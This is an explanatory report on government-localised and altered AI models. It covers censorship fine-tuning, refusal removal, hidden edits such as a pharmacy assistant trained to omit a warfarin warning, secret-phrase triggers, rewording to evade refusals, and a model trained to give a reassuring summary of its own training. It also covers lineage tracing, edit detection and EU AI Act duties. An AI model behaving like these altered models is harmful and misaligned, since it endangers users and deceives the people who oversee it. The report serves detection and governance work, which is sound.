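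| OpenAI's promise | ChatGPT for the public | A version for an organisation or government |
|---|---|---|
| No use for persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards for users' privacy | Yes | Yes |
| The same substance and balance of facts everywhere | Yes | Encouraged, not required |
| A notice when the law has removed something | Yes | Encouraged, not required |

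OpenAI says that its consumer promises may not make sense for every organisation, and that people can always use the consumer product instead. That is reasonable for a ministry drafting speeches in the government's voice, but less reassuring if the ministry uses the same version to answer citizens' questions about their rights. OpenAI could decide that a chatbot that follows the monarchy's political line breaks the ban on manipulation, but its published rules don't define where persuasion becomes manipulation.

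The consumer promises also have a gap. The *Model Spec* says that localisation should never override the main rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". If a law forbade criticism of a ruling family, ChatGPT could leave out the criticism, keep the praise and add a notice. The answer would then be more favourable to the family, even if every remaining fact were true.

OpenAI's work in the UAE has since grown. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four agreements signed on 2 November. Under one, OpenAI's models help officials check permit applications against the government's rules, starting with food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. A senior official said the partnership began early in the year (Essaid, 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing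 times*).

It is still unclear whether the government received the version that Albergotti's sources described, or what political line that version follows. The question is more pressing because of one of the November deals, a five-year agreement by G42's subsidiary Inception42 to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools. If pupils use ChatGPT through a school-managed account, the *Model Spec* only encourages the school to keep the consumer promises. The same may be true of OpenAI's student pilot in Estonia, which is part of ChatGPT Edu, its product for educational institutions.

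### Losing shared facts, or gaining a better local fit

The pessimistic view is that people in different countries will get incompatible accounts of the same events, and few will see anyone else's version. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, when they asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Models from all three groups refused some questions or played down important facts, and these omissions mostly suited the developer's domestic audience.

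Giving everyone the same model wouldn't solve the problem, because a model's answers can depend on the language of the question. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this effect to the text models learn from. The study compared a large public collection of Chinese training text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 1.64% of the documents in the collection shared long passages with those articles, which was 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword.

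Waight and colleagues then trained a small open model, Llama 2, on more Chinese text. After it was trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news had a weaker effect. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the commercial models GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers more favourable to Beijing when asked in Chinese instead of English.

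The last part of the study went beyond China and covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. Models tended to describe a government more favourably in its own country's language if the press there was less free. This is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues accept that each of their results could have other explanations. Together, the results are good evidence that governments have influenced foreign companies' models without asking for any edits, and probably without meaning to.

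An edit could therefore narrow the division as well as widen it. Someone could train a model to give the same account of a massacre in every language, or to give the official account in all of them.

The optimistic view is that a good model should give different answers in different places, and that getting the right answer for their own country doesn't leave anyone misinformed. Most work also has little to do with politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* found only 18 lasting refusals in 23,736 attempts by Chinese models. Fifteen of them came from three DeepSeek models that wouldn't answer the same five questions about a Chinese company, whose annual report quoted a speech by Xi Jinping.

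The political division is real but affects a fairly small share of what people use models for. The benefit of local versions is harder to judge. OpenAI's announcement describes what the Estonian pilot adds to ChatGPT but doesn't cover whether students learn more with it. Abu Dhabi's permit checker is a sensible use of local rules, but a general model with the right documents might do just as well.

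The two views conflict less than they seem to. Local versions are useful when the right answer depends on the country, as with a pension age. But if versions differ on a question that has the same answer everywhere, such as how many people an army killed, at least one of them is misleading its users. Disputed borders don't fit neatly into either category.

### The same method for a censor and a dissident

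Perplexity and a censor can use the same technique. Each collects questions on a subject, pairs them with the answers it prefers, and trains the model on the pairs. A censor might need few such pairs. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights on the mixture. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science barely fell.

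The edit also made the model more evasive about other subjects sensitive in China, and sometimes led it to skip its reasoning on ordinary science questions. A ministry that wanted to change only a model's answers to pupils about one border could unintentionally change how the model explains chemistry.

Removing censorship seems to take more care than adding it. A censor can use the same sentence for every question about Taiwan. When Naseh and colleagues trained the model on a fixed refusal, ten examples were enough to block 98.5% of the test questions. Somebody who wants the model to answer has to get the history right each time, and the answers from Perplexity's R1 1776 apparently weren't always accurate. Perplexity used 40,000 questions on 300 subjects, but comparing that with ten examples isn't a fair measure of how much harder its task was, because its model was almost a hundred times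 larger and the company may have used more questions than it needed.

Dissidents can share a model file without a government's permission. Albergotti expects governments to find AI models harder to control than social media, because open models are becoming small enough to run on phones and opposition groups could pass around their own versions. Restrictions can also be easy to get round. Liu and colleagues used software to reword political requests that Chinese models had refused in English, and 74.5% of the requests eventually worked.

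But a restriction can succeed without stopping everybody. Liu and colleagues point to research on Chinese censorship which found that a little extra effort deters most people, even when determined users can get past the restriction. A government can put its version of a model in every school and ministry, while a dissident has to persuade people one at a time to use a different one, and many of them won't know that anything is missing from the model they have.

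### What a notice would have to say

When the law requires OpenAI to remove information from a ChatGPT answer, OpenAI promises to tell the user in that answer what type of information it removed and why. This notice is more useful than a general warning in the terms of service, because the user sees it with the affected answer.

This kind of notice is easiest to provide when a separate filter removes the material, because the filter can record the removal and add the notice. An edit to the weights leaves no such record. R1, for example, gives Beijing's position on Taiwan directly, without first writing a fuller answer and deleting part of it. Someone who edited a model and wanted to tell users would have to train the model to add the notice, or run a second program to recognise the subjects that the edit affects.

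A notice about missing information also wouldn't cover a change of emphasis. A chatbot that follows the monarchy's political line might not leave out anything the law forbids, but still present every reform as a success. The user would need to know that the government had asked for this. Calling it a legal requirement would be misleading if it was only the customer's preference.

The notice also has to match the version and language that people use. Perplexity's description of R1 1776 was accurate for the higher-precision weights that Rager and colleagues tested but wrong for the rounded ones. Similarly, a deployer that tested a Chinese model only in English could easily underestimate how often it avoids answering political requests in Chinese.

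An adequate notice for a question about Taiwan might be: "This version gives the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, as Chinese law requires. Taiwan's government disagrees." A pupil who reads it learns that the position is disputed and who disputes it.

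## Whether an outsider can tell what was changed

A notice like that is only as reliable as the deployer who writes it. To check it, an outsider needs to know which base model the deployer started from, whether anyone altered that model, and what the alteration did. How much the outsider can find out depends heavily on whether they have the model's weights or can only chat with it.

| Question | With the weights | Through a chat window |
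|---|---|---|
| Which base model is this? | Usually answerable, unless someone has retrained the model heavily or disguised it | At best, which known models it resembles |
| Did anyone alter it? | Yes or no, if the original is available; otherwise only some kinds of edit show | Only if an answer gives it away |
| What did the alteration do? | Partly; somebody still has to test the answers | Only by asking about the right subject |

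### Tracing a model's parent

Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites research which found that more than 60% of the models on the site list no parent. Anyone who wants to know a model's parent has to look for evidence in the weights.

Comparing two models' weights can give evidence that one was derived from the other, because training starts from random numbers. Two developers who train models separately end up with unrelated weights, even if the models answer alike. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a compressed copy of a Mistral model with its original and got a similarity of 0.998, where 1 means identical. The same copy scored 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

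A direct comparison like this fails when the models differ in size, or when someone has reordered the weights in a way that leaves the answers unchanged. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) avoids both problems by describing each layer through its effect on tokens in both models' vocabularies, then measuring the angle between the two descriptions. The angle is 0 for identical models and close to 1.571 radians, a right angle, for unrelated ones, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. The table gives the median angle for several relationships between models.

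| Relationship between the two models | Median angle |
|---|---|
| One is a fine-tuned version of the other | 0.141 |
| One is a merger that includes the other | 0.146 |
| One is the other after much more general training | 1.441 |
| One learned from the other's answers | 1.568 |
| Unrelated, from the same laboratory | 1.568 |

Ritch tested the method on 83 pairs in which one model was known to come from the other. The method recognised all but one of them at a threshold that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs from different laboratories. It missed the pair containing a small Llama model that Meta had made by cutting down a larger one and then training the result on larger models' answers.

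The third row of the table matters for a model like Composer 2, because Cursor gave Kimi K2.5 a lot of further training on code. Such training can move the angle most of the way towards the value for unrelated models, though usually not all the way.

The fourth row shows a more basic limit. In distillation, one model learns from another's answers without copying any of its weights. A weight test on one of the smaller models distilled from R1, for example, would identify the model DeepSeek started from but not R1, which is the more likely source of any political restrictions.

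Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that anyone can use to compare a model with 37 known base models. It takes about two minutes and reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. In tests on 13 models whose makers had documented the parent, it identified the correct parent every time. It also made no false matches in 107 comparisons between models from different families. When the estimated probability of a match is between 50% and 90%, the tool labels the evidence inconclusive, because Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match.

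A dispute from July 2025 shows why such comparisons call for caution. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's. The figure means little without knowing that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7 on the same measure, and people argued over it for days before anyone made that comparison.

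The tool can also estimate each parent model's share of a merged model, which is useful because the most compliant uncensored model in Sokhansanj's tests was a merger. Most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights. If a weight is 2 in one parent, 6 in the other and 5 in the merger, the merger is one quarter the first parent and three quarters the second. With about half a million sampled weights of each type, small errors largely cancel out. For a model called Monarch-7B, whose maker had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But the inspector has to supply the list of possible parents, and if a real parent is missing from it, the estimated shares are misleading.

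Other weight tests have had similar success. Thakur and Khoury's *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) separated descendants from both independent and distilled models without error on its benchmarks. The good results mostly come from models whose makers weren't trying to hide anything. Ritch didn't test his method against anyone trying to hide a model's origins, and Bin Adil and Aamir warn that published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers had thought robust.

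Mistakes in the public record are easy to find. Ritch checked 101 parent labels on Hugging Face. Two models appeared unrelated to their listed parents, and several others were much closer to a different model. Eight versions from one project were labeled as derived from Qwen3-1.7B but almost exactly matched its less-trained base version. None of this suggests bad faith, but a school that relied on one of these labels would compare its variant with the wrong original.

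### Judging descent from answers alone

Statistical tests of independence estimate how likely two models would be to resemble each other as closely as they do if their developers had trained them separately. Suppose an inspector measures how closely a suspect model's predictions match Llama 3's, then does the same for 99 comparable models known not to come from Llama 3. If the suspect had also been trained independently, it would match more closely than all 99 only about one time in a hundred. Casper and colleagues see such tests as a possible way to enforce licences and study how models spread.

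Some tests need only the models' outputs, but an inspector using them can easily mistake similar behaviour for descent. Ritch compared his weight test with PhyloLM, which compares how models continue the same prompts. At the same rate of false matches, PhyloLM identified 66% of the parent-child pairs and the weight test identified 99%. PhyloLM also rated unrelated models from the same laboratory as more alike than models from different laboratories, presumably because a laboratory tends to train its models in similar ways.

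Resemblance also doesn't show which model came first. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, infer the order from the token probabilities that some services report. Fine-tuning a model on legal letters makes it assign higher probabilities to those letters, and any model built on it tends to inherit the increase. If model B predicts the letters much better than model A but is otherwise about the same, B was probably built from A.

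In a test on 25 small family trees, this method identified the right parent 74% of the time when the testers had the actual training examples. Guessing would have succeeded about 17% of the time in a typical tree. But the inspector must also know every subject used for fine-tuning and have every model in the family. An auditor hired by a company to check its supplier might have all this, but a customer of the pharmacy chain would not.

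A chat window usually shows only the final text, without output probabilities, and hidden instructions may change the answers. Someone could also add a false statement to the user's question before it reaches the model. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) examines how to detect this through an API that reports the ten most likely outputs.

### Watermarks, signatures and proof of training

A developer can prepare for these questions by marking a model before release. Casper and colleagues describe two ways to put a watermark in the weights. The developer can train the model to give an unusual response to a secret phrase, which someone could check through a chat window, or add a faint pattern of noise to the weights, which someone could check only with access to the file. A third kind of watermark changes how the software picks the model's words, but anyone who runs the model can switch it off.

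A watermark has to survive retraining and be faint enough that nobody notices or removes it, and Casper and colleagues report that researchers still struggle to achieve both. Even a perfect watermark would only identify the base model. If the pharmacy's assistant still carried Meta's watermark, an outsider could tell that it came from Meta's model but not whether the drug warning was intact.

Signed records are better at showing whether a file has changed. Software can reduce a file of any size to a short code, called a hash, which in practice changes if even one weight does. The developer publishes the hash with a digital signature that others can't forge. An inspector recalculates the hash from the file, and if the two match, nobody has altered it. This check is easy and certain, but it can't distinguish a harmless compressed copy from a sabotaged one. It also can't verify a model that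 the inspector can reach only through a chat window, since the deployer could show one file and run another.

Someone who modifies a model could sign the new version together with a description of the changes. The signature would prove who signed the description and that nobody had altered it since, but not that the description was true.

Proof of training is meant to fill that gap. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing everything about the process. Ideally, the pharmacy chain would prove that its assistant came from training a named base model on a fixed set of documents and nothing else. If someone had also secretly edited the model, the proof would fail. This would provide the verification that Youssef and colleagues called for.

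Repeating the training wouldn't be enough, because the same settings can produce a different model on another machine or with another version of the software. The proof would also cover only the training procedure, not the quality of the material. If the chain had slipped answers recommending ibuprofen into its documents, the proof would still confirm that it had trained the model on those documents as stated. Nobody can demand such a proof from someone who publishes a modified model anonymously.

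### Finding and undoing knowledge edits

An inspector who has both the variant and its base model can subtract one set of weights from the other. A typical knowledge edit then stands out, because it changes one or a few matrices and leaves the rest identical. The edit is much harder to spot if the modifier also fine-tuned the model, because it is then mixed in with billions of other changes.

Researchers have tried to detect edits without access to the original model. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained simple classifiers to recognise edited facts from a model's internal activity and the probabilities of its answers. The classifiers were reliable, but someone has to choose which facts to check. Detecting whether a model had been edited at all, and detecting edits from its answers alone, were left to later research. Youssef and colleagues added that edits calculated by a second network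 are harder to detect, especially when the facts differ from those used to train the classifier.

A year later, the same group identified the new answers without a list of suspected facts. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made hundreds of practice edits, each changing one fact. They then trained the rest of the model to output the new answer when given an edited matrix and a meaningless input. For a model edited to say that Tim Cook runs Apple, the correct output would be "Tim Cook". The method was right for 99% of edits to GPT-2 XL and 91% of edits to Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and nearly as accurate on types of fact not used in training.

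The inserted answer alone doesn't reveal which question was edited, but an inspector who knows that somebody inserted "Tim Cook" has far fewer facts to check. The practice edits require a copy of the same base model, so the method suits an inspector who already knows which base model was used. It also works better on edits that insert a name than on edits that remove a drug warning, which leave no new answer to recover.

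To undo edits, Youssef and colleagues used the fact that any matrix W is a sum of simple parts in order of size:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, and σ measures its size. A single-fact edit has the same form and must be large to override what the model learned before. It therefore tends to end up among the largest few parts, and deleting those may remove it.

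In GPT-2 XL, the first part was almost identical to the edit (similarity 0.98). In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several parts. The table shows the best result for each model when the researchers deleted up to 15 parts. They counted a deletion as successful if the next token matched what the model would have produced before the edit.

| Model | Original answer restored |
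|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 94% |
| GPT-J | 80% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 63% |

The method was least reliable on one of the newer models, and about a quarter of the edits survived there. The deletion didn't lower Llama 3's scores on six standard tests.

Deleting parts of a matrix can also indicate whether anyone edited it. Youssef and colleagues removed more and more parts and counted how many different continuations the model gave to random passages from Wikipedia. Edited versions of GPT-J gave 2.46 on average, and the original gave 1.37. The gap was smaller in Llama 3, at 1.84 against 1.36. These are averages, so an inspector with a single suspicious model would need to know how often unedited models score as high.

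If a ministry's model contains thirty correct pension edits and one piece of sabotage, removing every edit would also remove the correct figures. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reverse only selected edits. It weakens individual numbers within the largest parts of the edited weights instead of deleting whole parts. In one test on GPT-2 XL, this preserved 74% of the answers it was supposed to leave alone, compared with 21% when whole parts were deleted. But the ministry would first have to know which fact was false, and the method works best when the model contains a moderate number of edits.

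All of this research concerns fairly simple changes to single facts. Ordinary fine-tuning, which Yang and colleagues used to make models recommend ibuprofen with warfarin, doesn't leave such a compact trace. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) addresses the broader problem of describing what a fine-tuned model learned. One of the simpler methods it uses for comparison is to ask the model to summarise its latest training. Someone who wanted to hide a change could train the model to give a reassuring summary.

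### How many questions it takes

If the weights don't reveal what changed, somebody has to ask the model questions. Suppose an edit affects a share p of the questions people ask. The chance that one random question misses it is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent questions all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the edit at least once, the chance of missing it has to fall to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

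n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The last step works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Share of questions affected | Questions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | about 60 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

Refusal removal is easy to detect this way, because it affects a large share of harmful requests and the tester knows to try some. The pharmacy's edit is much harder to detect. If one customer in 20,000 asks about painkillers while taking warfarin, a tester would need about 60,000 random customer questions to have a 95% chance of including one like that. Random questions would almost certainly never trigger an edit that works only after a secret phrase.

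The arithmetic also assumes that the tester recognises the fault when it appears, which is hard when the fault is a missing sentence.

General tests miss narrow edits because one spoiled answer barely changes the score. On a test with 3,000 questions, it lowers the score by about 0.03 percentage points, far less than harmless changes do. If an edit removes the warning about taking warfarin with ibuprofen, a pharmacist who asks directly about that combination may need only one question to find it. If the warning disappears for only a third of the possible wordings, eight questions in randomly chosen wordings give a 95% chance of catching the edit. Choosing the right subject therefore saves far more work than any improvement in random testing, but it works only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

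Testers can spot a change more easily if they compare the variant's answers with the base model's. If the base model mentions bleeding in 19 answers out of 20 and the variant never does, a tester who isn't a pharmacist can see that something has changed. A tester with access to token probabilities can compare how likely each model is to mention bleeding, and so needs fewer repeated questions.

Comparing the modified model with the original doesn't reduce the number of random questions needed to reach the altered subject. The comparison also works best when the modifier changed little else. If the chain has trained its assistant to write shorter and warmer answers, nearly every answer will differ from the original's, and the missing warning will be one difference among thousands. Both models also need the same hidden instructions and the same numerical precision, or the tester may attribute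 a difference to the weights when one of those caused it.

### Too many variants to test

As an illustration, if 30 countries each had 200 organisations offering altered models, and each organisation updated its model four times a year, there would be 30 × 200 × 4 = 24,000 variants a year.

Asking each model 3,000 questions would produce 72 million answers. If a person took a minute to check each answer, the work would take 1.2 million hours, or roughly 700 people working full time for a year. Another AI model could do most of the checking, but if it raised a false alarm once in every 1,000 answers, people would have 72,000 false alarms to investigate. The test would reliably catch only edits that affect at least one question in 1,000, and each result would go out of date within about three months, when the organisation next updated its model.

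Tracing each variant to its parent model would be far cheaper. Ritch calculates that comparing 1,000 models of eight billion weights with one another would take about 17 hours and cost $30 on a rented machine, not counting the downloads. At that rate, processing all 24,000 in batches of 1,000 would cost $720. But most deployers would have to hand over their weights. Checking 24,000 variants against 37 base models would also take 888,000 comparisons, so a false match in just 1% of them would produce almost 9,000 mistaken links.

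The 3 ÷ p rule also shows why a small test with no errors proves little. Bin Adil and Aamir found no false matches in 107 comparisons. Three divided by 107 is 2.8%, so even if the comparisons were independent, a true error rate of almost 3% could have produced the same result. They interpret their perfect score as "no errors at this scale".

Random inspections would be more manageable. If 1% of the 24,000 variants were sabotaged, a random sample of about 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. A regulator could have specialists examine 300 models closely, with access to the weights and the base models. It would learn whether sabotage was happening, although it would probably find only a few of the 240 bad models. Casper and colleagues list evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved problem and suggest that tools for tracing models' origins could help. If 50 schools use the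 same variant, for example, one good test could cover them all.

### What model cards leave out

With so many variants, most people will have to rely on descriptions from the people who made them. On Hugging Face, these appear in a model card, a page that describes a model and its uses. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on the site in January 2026. All but two had a card, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy.

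The count of 376 models, or 75%, with safety information is probably too high. The keyword search included ordinary words such as "capabilities" and "availability", which can appear in a model card that doesn't discuss any danger. More popular models didn't have fuller safety documentation. The amount varied by developer, with Meta and Google generally writing more than Alibaba.

The model cards gave especially little information about where a model's behaviour came from. A developer may train a model on another model's answers, or use another model to grade its answers, but developers rarely record these influences in any standard form. Someone who downloads the model can't tell whether its tendency to refuse certain questions came from its developer or from another model.

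Chae and colleagues also describe "documentation decay", in which safety information becomes detached from a model as people alter it and pass it on. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 95% of harmful requests. A hospital fine-tunes the model on medical notes and copies the model card without repeating the test, so the 95% figure was never measured on the hospital's version. A hobbyist then compresses that version and uploads it with a two-line description. A clinic that downloads the compressed copy gets either an out-of-date figure or none. Chae and colleagues don't measure how often this happens, but it is unlikely to be rare, because fine-tuning can weaken safeguards and half of the repositories Sokhansanj studied held repackaged files.

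One proposed remedy is a standard safety card that lists the base model, any other models that influenced it, and how it behaved in specific tests. Each card would cover one release, and anyone who altered the model would have to update or replace the card. Under the same proposal, future cards could carry digital signatures, and hosts could automatically pass along information about a model's origins. If Hugging Face tested a model's weights to fill in its parent model instead of relying on the uploader, many of the missing and mistaken labels would disappear.

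Chae and colleagues accept that people who write their own cards will leave out unflattering facts. As with Twitter's figures for withheld tweets, outsiders can find such omissions only by checking against a second source. Chae and colleagues hope that audits and checks by hosts will provide that source.

### One good copy doesn't guarantee the next

An accurate model card can still mislead because it describes a single training run. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) point out in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* that organisations often reuse a method on new data or at each update. Chance affects each run, for example through the order of the training examples, and some runs fail.

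A review in October 2026 examined the model cards of 300 fine-tuned models: the 100 most downloaded and a random sample of 200 from the next 4,900. None of the cards reported how often training failed, and only three reported results from more than one run. Yet more than half of the cards in the random sample gave the random seed, the number used to start the random choices in training, which was usually 42.

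To find out how much runs vary, Choi and colleagues trained models to spot invented answers. They used nine base models and four amounts of training data, and ran each of the 36 combinations 59 times, for 2,124 runs. They counted a run as failed if its accuracy, averaged over true and invented answers, was below 70%. One combination averaged 88%, but 12 of its 59 runs failed, some of them doing little better than guessing. Of the 27 combinations that averaged above 70%, 15 failed more than one time in ten.

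The failure rate also depended heavily on the data. One small model never failed in 59 runs on its original task, but it failed in 20 of 29 runs when Choi and colleagues used the same procedure on conversations. A bank that borrows another bank's training method can't assume it will work as well on its own customers' letters.

This variation makes an inspector's job harder, because a difference between two variants may be an accident of training. Repeating the training several times would help tell a bad run from a deliberate change, but only the company is likely to have the data.

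Choi and colleagues propose adding a recipe card to the model card. Before training, whoever modifies the model would state what counts as a failure, how often failure is acceptable and how many runs they will make. Afterwards they would report every run, including those they discarded. The calculation is the same as for finding an edit with random questions. If 59 runs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the method fails less than one time in 20. It takes at least 22 runs without a failure to be 90% confident that it fails less than one time in ten.

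A recipe card therefore requires training and testing a model between 22 and 59 times. This is practical for the small models in the experiment, where 59 runs took less than seven minutes for the fastest model and about 2.6 hours for one with 14 billion weights. Few organisations could afford to fine-tune a trillion-weight model 59 times. A much stricter standard, 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one run in 100, would require at least 459 runs.

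The card also covers only the failures its writer chose to measure. A deliberate change to the training data would affect every run, so an assistant could omit the warfarin warning in all 59 runs and still pass a test of overall medical accuracy each time.

An outside auditor can check a recipe card without repeating every run. If a company reports no failures in 59 runs and three of the auditor's first five runs fail, the card is almost certainly wrong. But the auditor needs the training data as well as the finished model, and most outsiders never get that much access. A hospital that can't release patients' records could let the auditor repeat the training on the hospital's machines. Even then, outsiders couldn't be sure the hospital had counted every run it made.

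## Who is answerable for an altered model

Suppose an auditor shows that the pharmacy chain removed the warning about warfarin and ibuprofen from its assistant. A regulator who wants to act, or a customer who bled after following the assistant's advice, still needs a law that makes somebody responsible. The European Union's AI Act can apply to people who alter models. But under the European Commission's main test, they take on a developer's duties only if they use a great deal of computing power, and cheap edits use very little. Other rules may still apply to them, depending on what they use the model for, what it produces or whom it harms.

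### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act places most of its duties for AI models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it on the EU market under its own name. This applies wherever the provider is based, and even if the model is free. The duties cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and are much heavier for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that the abilities of the most advanced models could cause.

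Under the Act, modifying a model can produce a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how large the change has to be. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the altered model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

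If modifiers don't know the original figure, the Commission expects them to estimate it. If they can't, they use a fallback equal to a third of the compute threshold for that type of model. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic risk, so the fallback for models with systemic risk is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission generally treats a language model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP as general-purpose, so the fallback for other general-purpose models is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

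A modifier that crosses the threshold takes on duties only for the modification. It has to document the change (including any new sources of training data), adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the material it used. A modifier outside the EU also has to appoint a representative there. Modifiers that release the altered model under a free and open-source licence can skip the documentation and the representative. None of these duties requires a modifier to check whether the model still refuses dangerous requests or still warns people about their medicines.

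A modifier has many more duties if the original model has systemic risk. It must notify the Commission, evaluate the altered model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. An open-source licence does not exempt the modifier from these duties.

The one-third test applies only when someone other than the original developer changes the model. As Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains, the developer's own further training always counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses. The developer already has the full set of duties.

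The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, contains no new rule for anyone who modifies a model in the articles that define general-purpose models with systemic risk and set their providers' duties. The one-third test appears only in the Commission's guidelines, so it could change the test without new legislation. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

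### How much retraining crosses the threshold

A common estimate of training compute is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. Processing a token takes about two operations for each weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore used:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

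A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. If a bank fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, it uses:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The bank is below the threshold by a factor of 500,000. The table shows how much more training the same model would need to cross different thresholds.

| Threshold | Compute | Further training needed |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's draft of April 2025 | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | About 7 billion tokens |
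| The fallback for a model without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | About 79 billion tokens |
| A third of the original compute | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 trillion tokens |

The draft threshold described in Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* was the same for every model. Training on a given text takes more compute in a larger model, so someone altering a model with eight billion weights could have used about 63 billion tokens before reaching the threshold, compared with 7 billion for the larger model. The Commission says a relative threshold treats models of different sizes equally.

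The fallback threshold is a third of the compute of the smallest model in each class, which for this model is 63 times lower than the ordinary threshold. A modifier therefore faces a stricter test if the developer discloses too little for the modifier to find out or estimate the original model's training compute.

Both figures are far too high to cover a cheap edit. Yang and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples to make a model of this size recommend ibuprofen with warfarin to almost every patient. If each example was 1,000 tokens long and the model saw it once, the retraining was five million times too small to count. A threshold low enough to include it would also cover almost every school and bank that fine-tunes a model for harmless reasons.

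The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently cross the threshold, and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. Cursor's Composer 2, which had a lot of further training, is more likely than most variants to have crossed it. Whether it did depends on Moonshot's compute as well as Cursor's.

The threshold is only an indication, so the Commission could still decide that removing the refusals from a very capable model had changed its systemic risk significantly. But the Commission's own reasoning suggests that the original developer should answer for that risk. It puts duties on modifiers partly because, it argues, a developer can't reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change the risk. But any developer of an open model can foresee that somebody will remove its refusals. The Commission also won't accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a powerful model from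 the systemic-risk rules. A developer's assessment should therefore cover what its model can do without refusals, much as Tse and colleagues recommend.

### Why the Commission counts compute

A compute rule is predictable because the bank can work out before it starts whether it will become a provider, without running tests or asking a lawyer what "significant" means. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that a Commission spokesperson told reporters the similar test for general-purpose models should be fairly easy for companies to apply. The article cites Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above that test's threshold of 10²³ FLOP, with another 126 possibly above it.

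Hugging Face hosts thousands of uncensored variants, as well as models altered for other reasons. If every change made someone a provider, regulators would receive an enormous amount of paperwork, mostly about harmless models, and many small firms would probably stop adapting models. The one-third rule avoids both problems.

The rule also suits most of the duties it triggers. A modifier who uses that much compute has probably used a lot of new data, so it makes sense to ask what the data was and whether copyright law allowed its use. But compute is a poor guide to whether someone should check an altered model for danger, because a very small change can remove a safeguard.

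### Judging a change by its effects

Hacker and Holweg would combine a compute threshold with their test of likely consequences. They arrange the ways of adapting a model in order, from the lightest to the heaviest:

1. writing better prompts for the original model
2. adjusting settings, such as how random its answers are
3. giving it an organisation's documents to consult
4. combining such documents with detailed instructions in a custom chatbot
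5. fine-tuning it
6. distilling it into a smaller model.

This order is a reasonable guide to how much the modifier contributes, but not to how much harm the change could do. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a hidden instruction, which belongs near the top of the list, produced dangerous advice about as often as fine-tuning did. The scheme therefore needs the test of consequences.

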